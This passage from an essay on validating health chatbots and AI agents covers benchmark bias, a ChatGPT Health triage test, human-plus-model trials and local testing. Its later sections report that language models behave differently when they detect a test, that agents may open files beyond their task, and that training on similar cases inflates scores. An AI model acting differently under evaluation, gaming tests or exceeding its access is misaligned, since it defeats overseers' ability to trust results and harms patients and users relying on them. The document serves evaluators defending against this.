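The mix of questions matters as well. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks. Managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of the questions but is the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Preventive care accounted for 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits. Only 4.6% of questions explicitly concerned someone over 65.

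Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions about chronic disease well and 90% of all others. It would score 89% on the benchmarks' mix of questions, but 82% if the mix matched that of office visits. People may ask a chatbot different things than they ask a doctor, so records of actual chatbot use would be a better standard than office visits. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or managing a condition. Such data can guide what a benchmark should contain, but they don't measure how well the chatbot answered.

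Reweighting cannot help where a benchmark has almost no cases. The six benchmarks contained 73 questions involving suicidal thoughts, but only nine were in the newer sets, which include simulated conversations with a chatbot. If a chatbot handled all nine correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 28%. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide too little evidence to tell whether chatbots do worse on these questions.

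### An independent test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Within seven weeks, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reported an independent test of it. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as race, sex and reassurance from relatives, which gave 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

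In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. However, those 64 responses came from only four descriptions.

| Emergency | Responses with too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
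| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |

Sixteen versions of one case are like 16 patients from one hospital. They give a precise result for that case but provide little information about other cases. A prediction interval for a new emergency, calculated from these four rates, would run from 0 to 100%. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore good evidence of a problem with asthma attacks, but not an estimate of how many emergencies the service would miss.

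The test also found a serious fault in a situation that benchmarks rarely cover. One patient reported thinking about taking a lot of pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results.

### When evaluators disagree about the right answer

Open-ended advice often has no outcome that everyone accepts. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and changed only the form of the question and answer. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

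| Question and answer | Answers in the accepted range, all cases | Too little urgency, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own style, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's own style, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The error rate for the four emergencies tripled with free text, but all the free-text errors were advice to seek care the same day, which the scorers had to assign to one of the four levels. Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared, which a single letter cannot express. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency level in 0 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter and in 25 of 25 when it could write freely.

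A doctor then reviewed some of the hardest free-text answers without seeing the scores. In each of 15 disputed cases, the doctor agreed with at least one of the two AI scorers about what the model had recommended. But the doctor's own choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six of them. Much of the disagreement was therefore over medical judgment rather than how to read the answers.

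Hospitals have this problem too, as the three sepsis definitions at Mass General Brigham showed, and the same remedies apply. Evaluators can fix the scoring rule in advance, report results under each reasonable rule, and ask experts to score a sample without knowing which model produced it. They can also begin with tasks whose results can be checked, such as whether a payment matches an invoice. Those tasks may be easier than the rest, so evaluators should not treat a score on them as a measure of all of an agent's work.

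### Testing people together with the model

A chatbot's advice helps only if people describe their problem well and then act on the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each received a medical scenario and had to name possible conditions and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home.

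The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants then included one in their final answer in less than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's. Participants who used a model were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

Roughly a quarter of the cases therefore failed because the conversation did not produce the right suggestion, and another third failed because participants did not use the right suggestion they received. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message left out important information.

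Medical exam questions and simulated participants, the usual substitutes for real users, did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored below 20%. Simulated participants scored higher than real ones, and the two sets of scores were only weakly related. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind current ones, so these figures don't predict how users of current models would score. Better models may ask better questions, but only a new test with people would show whether that solves the problem.

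Trained users can benefit a great deal from language models. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students, in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without. The students probably knew better than the public which findings mattered. But *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* says the evidence is limited and mixed on whether such models improve clinicians' diagnoses in realistic settings. Results for one kind of user therefore do not reliably predict results for another.

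*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines. Researchers should keep the model version fixed, define which users and tasks the result applies to, and require stronger statistical evidence than usual for new claims (P below 0.005). They should also watch for people in the control group who use AI anyway. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. If a quarter of the control group uses it, that group's rate rises to 45%, and the measured benefit shrinks from 20 points to 15. Where colleagues share their work, researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole teams, rather than individuals, to use the model or work without it.

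### Models that change before the results appear

The trial with 1,298 people was published in 2026 but tested models from 2024. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic AI in medicine* that companies may change a model without notice, so the model name in a report may not identify which version researchers tested. Most evidence in the 557 studies of medical agents they reviewed came from benchmarks, simulations and old records.

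The speed of change is a good reason not to rely on a single large validation, and it makes recurring local validation more valuable. An organisation can keep a set of its own tasks with verified answers and run every new version on it. Reusing the same tasks makes comparisons between versions more precise. Suppose two versions each complete about 80% of 400 tasks and get different results on 40 of them. The standard error of the difference in their completion rates is then 1.6 percentage points. If each version had its own random sample of 400 tasks, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the organisation would need about 1,280 tasks per version to get the same precision as with the shared set.

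The organisation should keep the tasks private and replace some of them regularly. A developer who trains a model on similar cases can raise its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere, as happened in Anthropic's experiment with fictional dilemmas. Trials with people take longer to repeat, so it makes sense to reserve them for major changes in a model or in how people use it.

### Models that recognise a test

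Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that language models also change their behaviour when they detect that they are being evaluated. A sepsis formula cannot do this, because it receives only the patient's data and gives the same output for the same data in a test and on the ward.

In the notation used earlier, the model f is the same in both settings, but its input x contains clues that are common in tests (P) and rare in use (Q), such as an unusually tidy set of files or a customer with no earlier messages. The model's behaviour can depend on these clues, as the New York hip-fracture model depended on the scanner. A second hospital with other scanners can expose a scanner shortcut, but a second test of a language model may contain the same kinds of clue as the first, so adding more test sites does not solve the problem.

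A membership model built to separate test tasks from real ones can help assess the risk that a language model can distinguish them. If the membership model's AUROC is 0.95, a capable language model can probably distinguish them too. An AUROC near 0.5 is more reassuring but doesn't rule this out, because the language model may detect a difference that the membership model did not.

The organisation can also score a random sample of real work after the agent has finished it, and compare the failure rate with the rate in tests of similar tasks. The evaluator has to match or reweight the tasks before comparing the rates, because the agent may do worse in real use due to harder tasks or missing data. This check cannot prevent the failures it finds, so the organisation should begin with work it can undo.

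### What organisations can adopt now

Organisations can already run useful local validations of chatbots or agents that produce documents, code or answers for staff.

1. Name the tasks, the users and the decision that the score will support.
2. Draw a random sample of recent tasks for which staff have verified the right result. Dropping the awkward ones would repeat the mistake of the vendor who left out the fifth organisation.
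3. Fix the model version, instructions, tools and scoring rule, and state in advance what result would be too poor.
4. Run the model without using its output, and score the results by type of task and by language.
5. Set the rule for human review from these results, and check how people perform when they work with the model.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

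Developers can help by publishing results for every organisation that tested a model, with a prediction interval. They can also disclose how many versions they tried, which leaderboards do not always require.

Evaluators need other methods for rare but serious failures, because random sampling would take far too long to find most of them. If an agent causes no serious harm in 200 test tasks, the true rate could still be 1.5%, or 150 cases in 10,000 tasks. Evaluators can search for failures deliberately, but the failure rate in such a search does not estimate the rate in normal use.

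Silent trials are also harder to run for agents that act. A sepsis model can produce its score without affecting the patient, but an agent that sends an email needs the reply before it can take the next step. The evaluator can run the agent in a copy of the organisation's systems with simulated replies, although the copy may differ from the real system and may contain clues that it is a test. Fan and colleagues argue that the more freely a system chooses its steps, the more important it is to evaluate those steps as well as the final result. For example, an agent might complete a refund correctly after opening files it had no reason to read.

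There is also no good way yet to decide which organisations count as comparable. Two companies may use the same agent for entirely different work, without anything like the shared type of ward and definition of death that can make two hospitals comparable. Until researchers have tested the same agents at many organisations and learned which differences matter, buyers can use a prediction interval from other organisations as a warning about the spread of results, but not as a substitute for their own test.
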